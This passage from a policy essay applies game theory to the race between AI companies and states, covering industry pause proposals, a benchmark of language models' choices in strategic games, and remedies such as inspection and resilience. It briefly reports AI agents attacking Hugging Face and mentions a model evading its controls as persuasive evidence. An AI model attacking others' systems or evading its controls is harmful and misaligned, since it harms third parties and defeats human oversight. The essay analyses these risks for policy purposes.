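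The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", since everyone might be safer if all slowed down together but anyone who slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. In both games, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing (R > P), which rules out deadlock, and racing is better than stopping alone (P > S), which rules out harmony and chicken. The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that all the others had stopped, which the description doesn't cover.

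Comments by some signatories hint at different games. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure favours those who hurry most and take the greatest risks, which suggests that someone who races while others hold back would gain. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared that in an international race "it is likely that no nation will win". If a lone racer would lose too, the game is more likely to be a stag hunt.

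Company leaders have since made more specific offers. In September Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

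Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and has begun working with such evaluators. The other steps depend on other people. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the September call, Parekh reports, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the competing companies, had dissented two days earlier.

In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one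 only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

### Stag hunt, cheap talk or a lead to protect

These offers have at least three possible explanations. The companies may be in a stag hunt, and would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case a promise to slow down if others do is cheap talk, because a company gives up nothing by making it and would break it once the others had slowed. Or the leading companies may want rules that protect their position.

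Sacks prefers the last explanation. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he had presented the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the new push for reform, was "orchestrated". He also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) endorses that challenge.

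A company's failure to stop alone doesn't show that it is insincere, because in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a company does worse by stopping alone than by racing with the others. Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to stop, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Even companies that trusted one another completely might therefore have to ask the US government for help.

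Sacks makes a stronger case about motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential $30 trillion market. A company in the lead might want to slow the race even if it saw no danger.

To see what a follower would want, suppose two companies share a market worth 100, of which the leader has 60 and the follower 40. If they race, each can expect 50, less its spending on the race and its share of the expected harm from a catastrophe. If both pause, they keep what they have.

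| Each company's cost of racing | Expected harm to each from racing | Leader's gain from a pause | Follower's gain from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 35 | 15 |

In the first row only the leader gains, so support from followers would be surprising. Several followers did support the September call, which counts against the idea that it was just a way to protect Anthropic's lead. But the second row shows that a follower may want a pause to save money even when there is no danger, and Axios describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Established companies might also all gain from rules that new competitors could not afford to follow. The companies' agreement is therefore consistent with a real fear of catastrophe but doesn't prove it.

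A speed limit such as Amodei's waiting period tends to preserve the order of the race. If every company moved at half its former pace, a follower six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present position. A capability limit like Altman and Brockman's requires the leader to stop first while the others catch up, unless it can show that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic leads OpenAI, so each company has proposed the kind of rule that suits its place in the race. This may be a coincidence, and either rule might still make everyone safer. The leader would also give something up under a speed limit if its strongest model would otherwise have helped it pull further ahead.

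The two companies are already arguing over how to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards other training methods. If he is right, a company could comply with the limit while still racing, and its rivals would have little reason to trust it. A company that wanted to delay an agreement could raise the same objections, but it probably wouldn't start by publishing its own figures.

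Companies have also acted alone. Anthropic's outside evaluators make it easier to catch the company breaking a promise, but they don't reduce its ability to race. OpenAI went further after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and paused its own training without waiting for others to do the same. In a strict prisoner's dilemma or failed stag hunt, it would not have stopped while its rivals continued. It probably paused because another such incident would have hurt the company itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or government action, while a short pause did it little harm. For a few weeks, pausing may have been its best move whatever its rivals did. This is weak evidence about whether a company would pause alone for a year or two, since it could lose its place at the frontier.

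### A referee for the companies

Unlike rival states, rival companies in the United States are subject to a government that can punish them. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well, as Parekh recounts. If the government required every American company to slow down, each could comply without wondering whether its domestic competitors would, so it would not matter much whether their game had been a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

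The US government has so far chosen a lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. While the accord is voluntary, it can reassure a company that wants to slow down, but it would hardly restrain one that gained by cheating.

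In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to work together, and wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies are asking government to coordinate them. If they are in a stag hunt and competition law allows it, they could begin without a new law, but in a prisoner's dilemma only an enforcer could deliver the coordination the lawmakers want.

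American law would still not cover Chinese developers, which matters even to a company that trusts all its American competitors. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Domestic enforcement could make such an agreement easier to offer, because a government that controls its own companies can promise that they will comply.

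### Exercises with human players

Researchers can watch people make these choices in role-playing exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games from 2020 to 2024. It reports that races were destabilising, and that international agreements often emerged but players struggled to make them robust.

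The agreements suggest that many players were not in deadlock, since they saw something to gain from cooperation. Their fragility is harder to interpret because the players' moves would look the same in two different games. An agreement fails in a prisoner's dilemma because each player is tempted to cheat, and in a stag hunt because each suspects the other will cheat. The evidence is also limited to facilitators' observations of invented crises, in which the designers' rules partly determine how much a player can gain by racing.

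In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior American officials in a crisis involving advanced AI. The exercises can show how one government might weigh its options under pressure, and where it lacks information or plans. They show less about which game the rivals are playing, because that also depends on how the Chinese government ranks the outcomes, which RAND can only guess.

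Future exercises could separate greed from fear more directly. Before each round, the organisers could privately ask each team what it would do if it knew its rival would hold back, and what it would do if it knew its rival would race. They could then carry out whichever answer matched the rival's actual move, which would give teams a reason to answer honestly. A team that would race in both cases has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and one that would match its rival's move has those of a stag hunt. The answers would still come from players rather than presidents, but they would help show why a team races, which is hard to tell from its moves alone.

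### How language models choose

Governments and companies may increasingly ask AI systems for advice on such decisions, or let them decide. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 language models behave in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six types of game. The scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts.

Cobben and colleagues started from 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. A language model, GPT-5.1, judged that 604 of these involved real strategic interaction, and matched each to every one of six games that could plausibly describe it. The average risk matched three. The matching was deliberately inclusive, but it illustrates that describing a danger does little to establish which game it fits. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story and payoffs for each pairing, and the researchers discarded those that the model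 rated as unrealistic or unclear.

In 61 per cent of cases, the models chose the action that was best for the two players combined. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that action is restraint.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
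| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

The results for chicken look somewhat better than they should, because the scoring often rates an outcome where one player gives way as highly as mutual restraint.

Gemini 3 Flash behaves most like a self-interested player that trusts its rival. It usually races in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the dominant strategy, and usually holds back in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 hold back more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the reverse of what the payoffs would suggest. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly race in both.

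These figures illustrate the problem of inferring a game from behaviour, using cases where the game is known. Suppose an observer sees a model race and knows only that the scenario was equally likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The chance that it was a prisoner's dilemma rises to 85 per cent if the model is Gemini 3 Flash, but only to 55 per cent if it is DeepSeek V3.2. If it is GPT-5.2, the chance falls to 37 per cent, so racing is evidence of a stag hunt. An observer has to know how a player tends to behave before they can infer the game from its behaviour, and nobody has watched a government play hundreds of games with known payoffs.

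Cobben and colleagues had two people read 30 of their scenarios without seeing the payoffs, and the two agreed on the game in 26 cases. The payoffs were in the right order in 99.7 per cent of all scenarios. Still, one model both wrote and graded the stories, and each story included a ranking of the outcomes, which real governments have to work out for themselves. Companies have since replaced many of the tested models with more capable ones, which may choose differently. Changing the games raised the share of socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and mediation worked best.

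In one prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus advised accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised accelerating. If the minister followed Claude's advice and the rival followed Grok's, the minister would end up with what the scenario describes as "by far my worst case".

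## What happens when the remedy is matched to the wrong game

The minister in that scenario had a ranking of the outcomes, but a real government has to choose a remedy without knowing how its rival ranks them. A remedy that works in one game can fail or do harm in another.

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** (penalties for racing) | Works if the expected penalty is large enough | May cost more than it adds, or look like preparation for an attack | Works if the penalty is automatic, but imposing it may cause the disaster |
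| **Assurance** (evidence of one's own restraint) | The rival exploits it | Works if trust passes the threshold | Invites the rival to race |
| **Commitment** (giving up the option to yield) | Leaves the rival racing and rules out a later deal | Starts the race that both wanted to avoid | Works if only one side does it |

Suppose state A convinces state B that it will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, B races, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by racing too. In Clifton's game of chicken, B also races, and A gets −1 instead of the 0 it hoped for. Jervis notes that a state that plainly values cooperation gives its partners something to threaten. Charles de Gaulle won concessions from the other members of the Common Market by threatening to break it up. A government that constantly talks about its fear of an AI catastrophe might give other states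 similar leverage.

Now suppose A thinks the game is chicken and commits irreversibly to racing. If the game is actually a stag hunt, B's best reply is to race too, and both get 1 instead of 3. Jervis warns that coercion is likely to fail unless mutual defection is the other side's worst outcome, and that in the long run it may convince the other side that the state using it is aggressive. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, B would have raced anyway, so A gains nothing from its commitment and can no longer accept an enforced agreement that would have given it 2.

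Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* points out that one side may intend something as a punishment and the other may regard it as a reward. A rival in deadlock prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so a threat to race unless it signs a treaty gives it a reason not to sign.

Enforcement is the remedy that does the least harm when applied to the wrong game. In Clifton's game of chicken, racing alone is worth only 1 more than mutual restraint, so any automatic penalty above 1 would remove the temptation to race alone. But if the penalty is that the other side races too, imposing it causes the disaster both sides fear.

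In a stag hunt, enforcement is wasted if two states already trust each other enough to hold back. A system that takes 0.5 from each state's payoff would leave them with 2.5 instead of 3. If they would otherwise race, the same system could raise their payoffs from 1 to 2.5, so it is worth having when trust is low. But the means of punishment can reduce trust further, because a cyberweapon that could disable a cheat's data centres could also disable an honest state's. If state B holds back only when its trust in state A is at least 50 per cent, and A's preparations lower that trust from 60 to 40 per cent, B will race.

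### Threats, concessions and two models of war

Political scientists were having a version of this argument by the 1970s. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasted two explanations of how wars start, which the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares.

In the spiral model, conciliation is the safer policy. If a state punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour, the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The state concludes that it was too lenient and punishes the rival again, until a minor difference has grown into a confrontation. Firmness is safer in the deterrence model. If a state makes concessions there, expecting the same improvement, the rival takes them for weakness and demands more. When the state finally threatens to fight, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

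Greed and fear, the two motives that distinguish the games, help show where the spiral and deterrence models apply. A state in a stag hunt has fear but no greed, so threats make it more likely to race, as in the spiral model. A state in chicken has greed but no fear in this sense, since it would yield to a rival that was sure to race. Firmness therefore restrains it, while concessions encourage it to race, as in the deterrence model. A state in a prisoner's dilemma has both motives, so it has to expect a penalty for racing and also needs protection if it holds back. A policy of only threats or only concessions addresses just one of these motives.

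MIT OpenCourseWare lists several questions for deciding between the models. Does the rival want more than it admits, and does it see itself as an aggressor? Are its demands legitimate? Is it strong enough to think its threats produced the concession? Would the concession make it better able to take more? For AI, the last two questions weigh against giving a rival superpower advanced chips or model weights, which it could use to build still more powerful systems. Offering to share safety research or promising not to attack the rival's data centres is less risky because it adds less to the rival's power.

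Britain and France answered such questions differently about Germany between the world wars. According to Jervis, France saw Germany as the greater threat, kept a larger army and reacted quickly when Germany asserted itself. Britain thought conciliation could turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Jervis suggests that French firmness may have created needless hostility in the 1920s. But Britain, partly because of its views on how the First World War had begun, later treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. That policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it "helped destroy Europe". Britain may therefore have judged Germany better in the 1920s, and France in the 1930s.

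A government can miss the signs of a spiral if it assumes that its rival knows it is peaceful. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. An American official who called a US lead in AI purely defensive, and took Chinese alarm as proof of hostile plans, would make the same mistake.

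But some spirals don't depend on a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes one kind that stems from the security dilemma, in which a state knowingly takes measures for its own safety that also threaten others. Better communication would do little to stop such a spiral. The state would need a way to protect itself that threatened its rival less.

### Whether losing is worse than racing

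In a 1971 article, the political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken as models of international politics. He associated the prisoner's dilemma with the security dilemma, and chicken with crises in which each state tries to make the other back down. The two games differ only in whether holding back alone (S) is worse than both sides racing (P). Two officials who disagree only about that comparison may recommend opposite policies.

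American officials and scientists had such a disagreement in 1949 and 1950 over whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain" (quoted in Jervis). The two sides were arguing about S. If the advocates were right, falling behind was worse than a race, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If the opponents were right, S may have been higher than P, and the United States could have held back even against a Soviet programme.

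The United States went ahead, so nobody found out what the Soviet Union would have done with a lead. It is similarly hard to find out how much a lead in AI would matter. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, while Fearon doubts that any lead could subdue a well-prepared nuclear power. Racing would show which of them is right only if somebody lost.

### When each side sees a different game

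Two governments can also see different games in the same technology. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks in the same way, and acknowledge that differing perceptions would change their choices. Suppose again that Country 1 puts the shared harm from haste at 4, so it faces a stag hunt, while Country 2 puts it at 1, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance from Country 1 would not change Country 2's choice, because Country 2 would race even if it believed Country 1 would hold back.

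A penalty that lowers each country's expected payoff from racing by 2 would help. Country 2's payoff from racing alone would fall from 7.4 to 5.4, below the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. Its payoff from mutual racing would fall from 5 to 3, still above the 2.6 it gets by holding back alone. Country 2 would then be in a stag hunt too, with a trust threshold of 40 per cent, and Country 1's threshold would fall from 60 to 10 per cent. Assurance could then give both countries enough trust to hold back, although neither remedy would have worked alone.

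Country 1 might instead try to persuade Country 2 that the danger is greater than it thinks. With these numbers, Country 2 would have to raise its estimate of the harm from 1 to more than 2.4. But Country 1 would give the same warning if it were ahead and wanted to stay ahead. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to stress its gains from cooperating and play down its gains from exploiting the other side, so the other side has good reason to discount what it hears. Evidence that Country 2's own scientists could reproduce, such as an experiment in which a model evades its controls, would probably be more convincing than a warning.

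Sometimes both states are in a stag hunt, but each thinks the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. Each then demands heavy enforcement and takes the other's demand as a sign of hostility. A state can help by showing that it is unable, as well as unwilling, to exploit its rival. The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of chicken between nuclear powers, but Nikita Khrushchev also offered this kind of reassurance. When he indicated that he would withdraw the missiles, he stressed to John F. Kennedy that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States, so the Americans had no reason to strike first.

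### Choosing a policy without knowing the rival

A government that doesn't know what kind of rival it has can still compare policies. Suppose state A has the payoffs of a stag hunt, with R = 10, T = 5, P = 0 and S = −20, and considers three kinds of rival:

- A reciprocator is in a stag hunt too, and does whatever it expects A to do.
- A bully has the payoffs of Clifton's game of chicken. It races if it expects A to hold back, and yields if A is sure to race.
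- A would-be ruler has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and values ruling alone so highly that it will race whatever A does.

A announces its policy, and the rival believes it. A can race, hold back unconditionally, or hold back and race only if inspectors find a violation. Inspection lowers A's payoff by 1 and catches a violation early four times in five.

| A's policy | Payoff against a reciprocator | Against a bully | Against a would-be ruler |
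|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hold back unconditionally | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Hold back while inspections are clean | 9 | 9 | −5 |

Inspection deters the bully because cheating would lose it 0.6 on average, so it prefers mutual restraint. It would gain 1 if A didn't notice, but four times in five A would catch it and race, and it would have to yield and lose 1. The would-be ruler cheats despite inspection. Four times in five A finds out in time and both race, but one time in five A suffers the full loss of 20.

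A's best policy depends on how likely it thinks each kind of rival is.

| Reciprocator | Bully | Would-be ruler | Race | Hold back unconditionally | Hold back while inspections are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 0 | **8.5** | 8.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 1 | −5 | **4.8** |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | −11 | **0.6** |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | **0.5** | −17 | −2.2 |

Unconditional restraint is best only when A is almost sure it can trust its rival, and even then it saves little more than the cost of inspection compared with conditional restraint. Racing is best only when A is fairly sure that the rival wants to rule. Conditional restraint is best between these two levels of trust, and that range can be wide. The next table leaves out the bully and varies the quality of inspection and the loss from being left behind.

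| Chance of early detection | Payoff if A holds back and an undetected rival races | Conditional restraint is best if the chance of a would-be ruler is between |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 10% and 45% |
| 80% | −20 | 6% and 64% |
| 80% | −100 | 1% and 30% |
| 98% | −100 | 1% and 75% |

In the third row, fear of permanent subjection makes A give up on restraint much sooner, but better inspection more than offsets this.

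The example assumes that A can catch up once it discovers a violation. To do so, A would need chips, electricity and researchers in reserve, and a reciprocator might mistake those reserves for preparations to race. If A couldn't catch up, conditional restraint would be little better than unconditional restraint, unless the threat alone deterred the rival.

### Measures that help in more than one game

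People who disagree about the game may still agree on some policies. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs a reasonably stable security architecture among rivals before it can build the institutions that would let people live with AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. A measure that makes restraint more attractive in several games would contribute to that stability without anyone having to settle which game applies.

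**Shrinking the first-mover advantage** is the most widely useful remedy. Suppose an arrangement takes an amount *k* from a state that races alone and gives it to the rival that held back. Once *k* exceeds 1, restraint becomes the better move in all three standard matrices, whatever the rival does.

| Game | T, R, P, S before | T, R, P, S when k = 1.2 | Game afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.8, 2, 1, 1.2 | Harmony |
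| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0.8, 3, 1, 1.2 | Harmony |
| Chicken | 1, 0, −10, −1 | −0.2, 0, −10, 0.2 | Harmony |

The amount is small only because the payoffs are small. If a would-be ruler valued ruling alone at 100 and mutual restraint at 2, *k* would have to exceed 98, and someone would have to collect it from the most powerful state in the world.

**Protecting the loser** raises S. In a stag hunt this helps, because it lowers the trust threshold and gives a state time to see what its rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma the effect is less certain. If S rises above P and T stays the same, the game becomes chicken, and a rival that expects the protected state to yield has a reason to race. The protection therefore also has to make ruling alone less valuable.

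Nuclear weapons might do both. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that states can better protect their ability to retaliate, even against an opponent with AGI. They could use submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. They could also program missiles on isolated computers so that nobody could hijack their guidance after launch, though he calls this dangerous. A leader might even want its rival to take some of these steps. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. But Jervis notes that a secure rival is harder to coerce and may feel safe enough to act aggressively.

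Detecting cheating helps in a stag hunt by building trust and in a prisoner's dilemma by making punishment possible. Abraham and colleagues recommend verification for both reasons. Verification works better in small steps. If two states each put a tenth of their chips under inspection, checked the result and then added another tenth, neither would risk much in any single exchange.

In a chapter of the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making cheating easier to see. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that separate military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. But a system labeled civilian could still give its owner a decisive advantage by automating research.

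### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Some strategists want to combine several of these measures. Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics, proposes a strategy for the United States that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
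2. The United States gathers as much intelligence as it can on foreign AI programmes, and on misuse and loss of control, so that it can tell who was responsible for an attack.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disable by dispersing, concealing and defending data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to work through disruption.

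Mazarr's proposal centres on resilience. He wants each side to be able to retaliate after any attack, as in the Cold War. He expects a growing number of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure, rather than one leap to world domination. He concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change everything, and that leaders' beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts.

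The promise in this plan covers only the decision whether to attack. Both states go on building, so the plan tries to make mutual racing and second place less dangerous rather than solve a prisoner's dilemma over decisive AI. If superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects, that could be enough, and neither side would have to trust the other to stop building. But if it arrives suddenly, the promise would rule out attack, one of the few penalties that could work against a state seeking permanent rule.

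The elements also conflict with one another. A rival cannot easily tell spending meant to keep level from spending meant to win. Dispersing and concealing data centres protects them from attack but also hides them from inspectors, who can reliably find only the large ones. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would be too weak because the two countries trust each other so little, and he presents the whole proposal as tentative.

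### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller go further than Mazarr in setting aside the question of who wins. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The goal is to avoid disaster and keep American options open whatever course the technology takes.

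The case for such a hedge is that a sprint depends on several things all going right. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique of the strategy, lists five from Frelinger and Mueller's paper: the United States gets AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent.

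Resilience also depends less than other remedies on knowing the rival. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards. Retaliation requires knowing whom to punish, which may be impossible after covert sabotage, but a backup data centre works no matter who destroyed the first. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack at all, since it might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. If so, threats could create needless hostility, while the main harm from hardening buildings would be wasted money.

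The cost of protection is disputed. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy "relatively low-cost", although it involves redundant facilities, protection for staff and new government agencies, and might slow innovation. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) instead treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy. Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If protection slowed progress by 5 per cent, it would save as much time as it lost, on average, by preventing an attack that had a 10 per cent chance each year of setting work back six months.

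The critique also argues that Beijing would probably not see hardened data centres as defensive, because a state preparing a bid for dominance would want to harden them too. It adds that Frelinger and Mueller are inconsistent, because they criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet want a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The two tasks do differ, since a new missile, unlike an algorithm, has to leave the laboratory for testing. But a state can develop and test cyberweapons in private, so the distinction offers little help against them.

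The most serious objection to resilience is speed. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. Countermeasures that took two years to build would be useless against a rival that could make its lead permanent in one. Resilience could also protect a faction that used AI to seize power in Washington. The faction would inherit the hardened and concealed data centres, which would be as hard for its domestic opponents to disable as for a foreign enemy.
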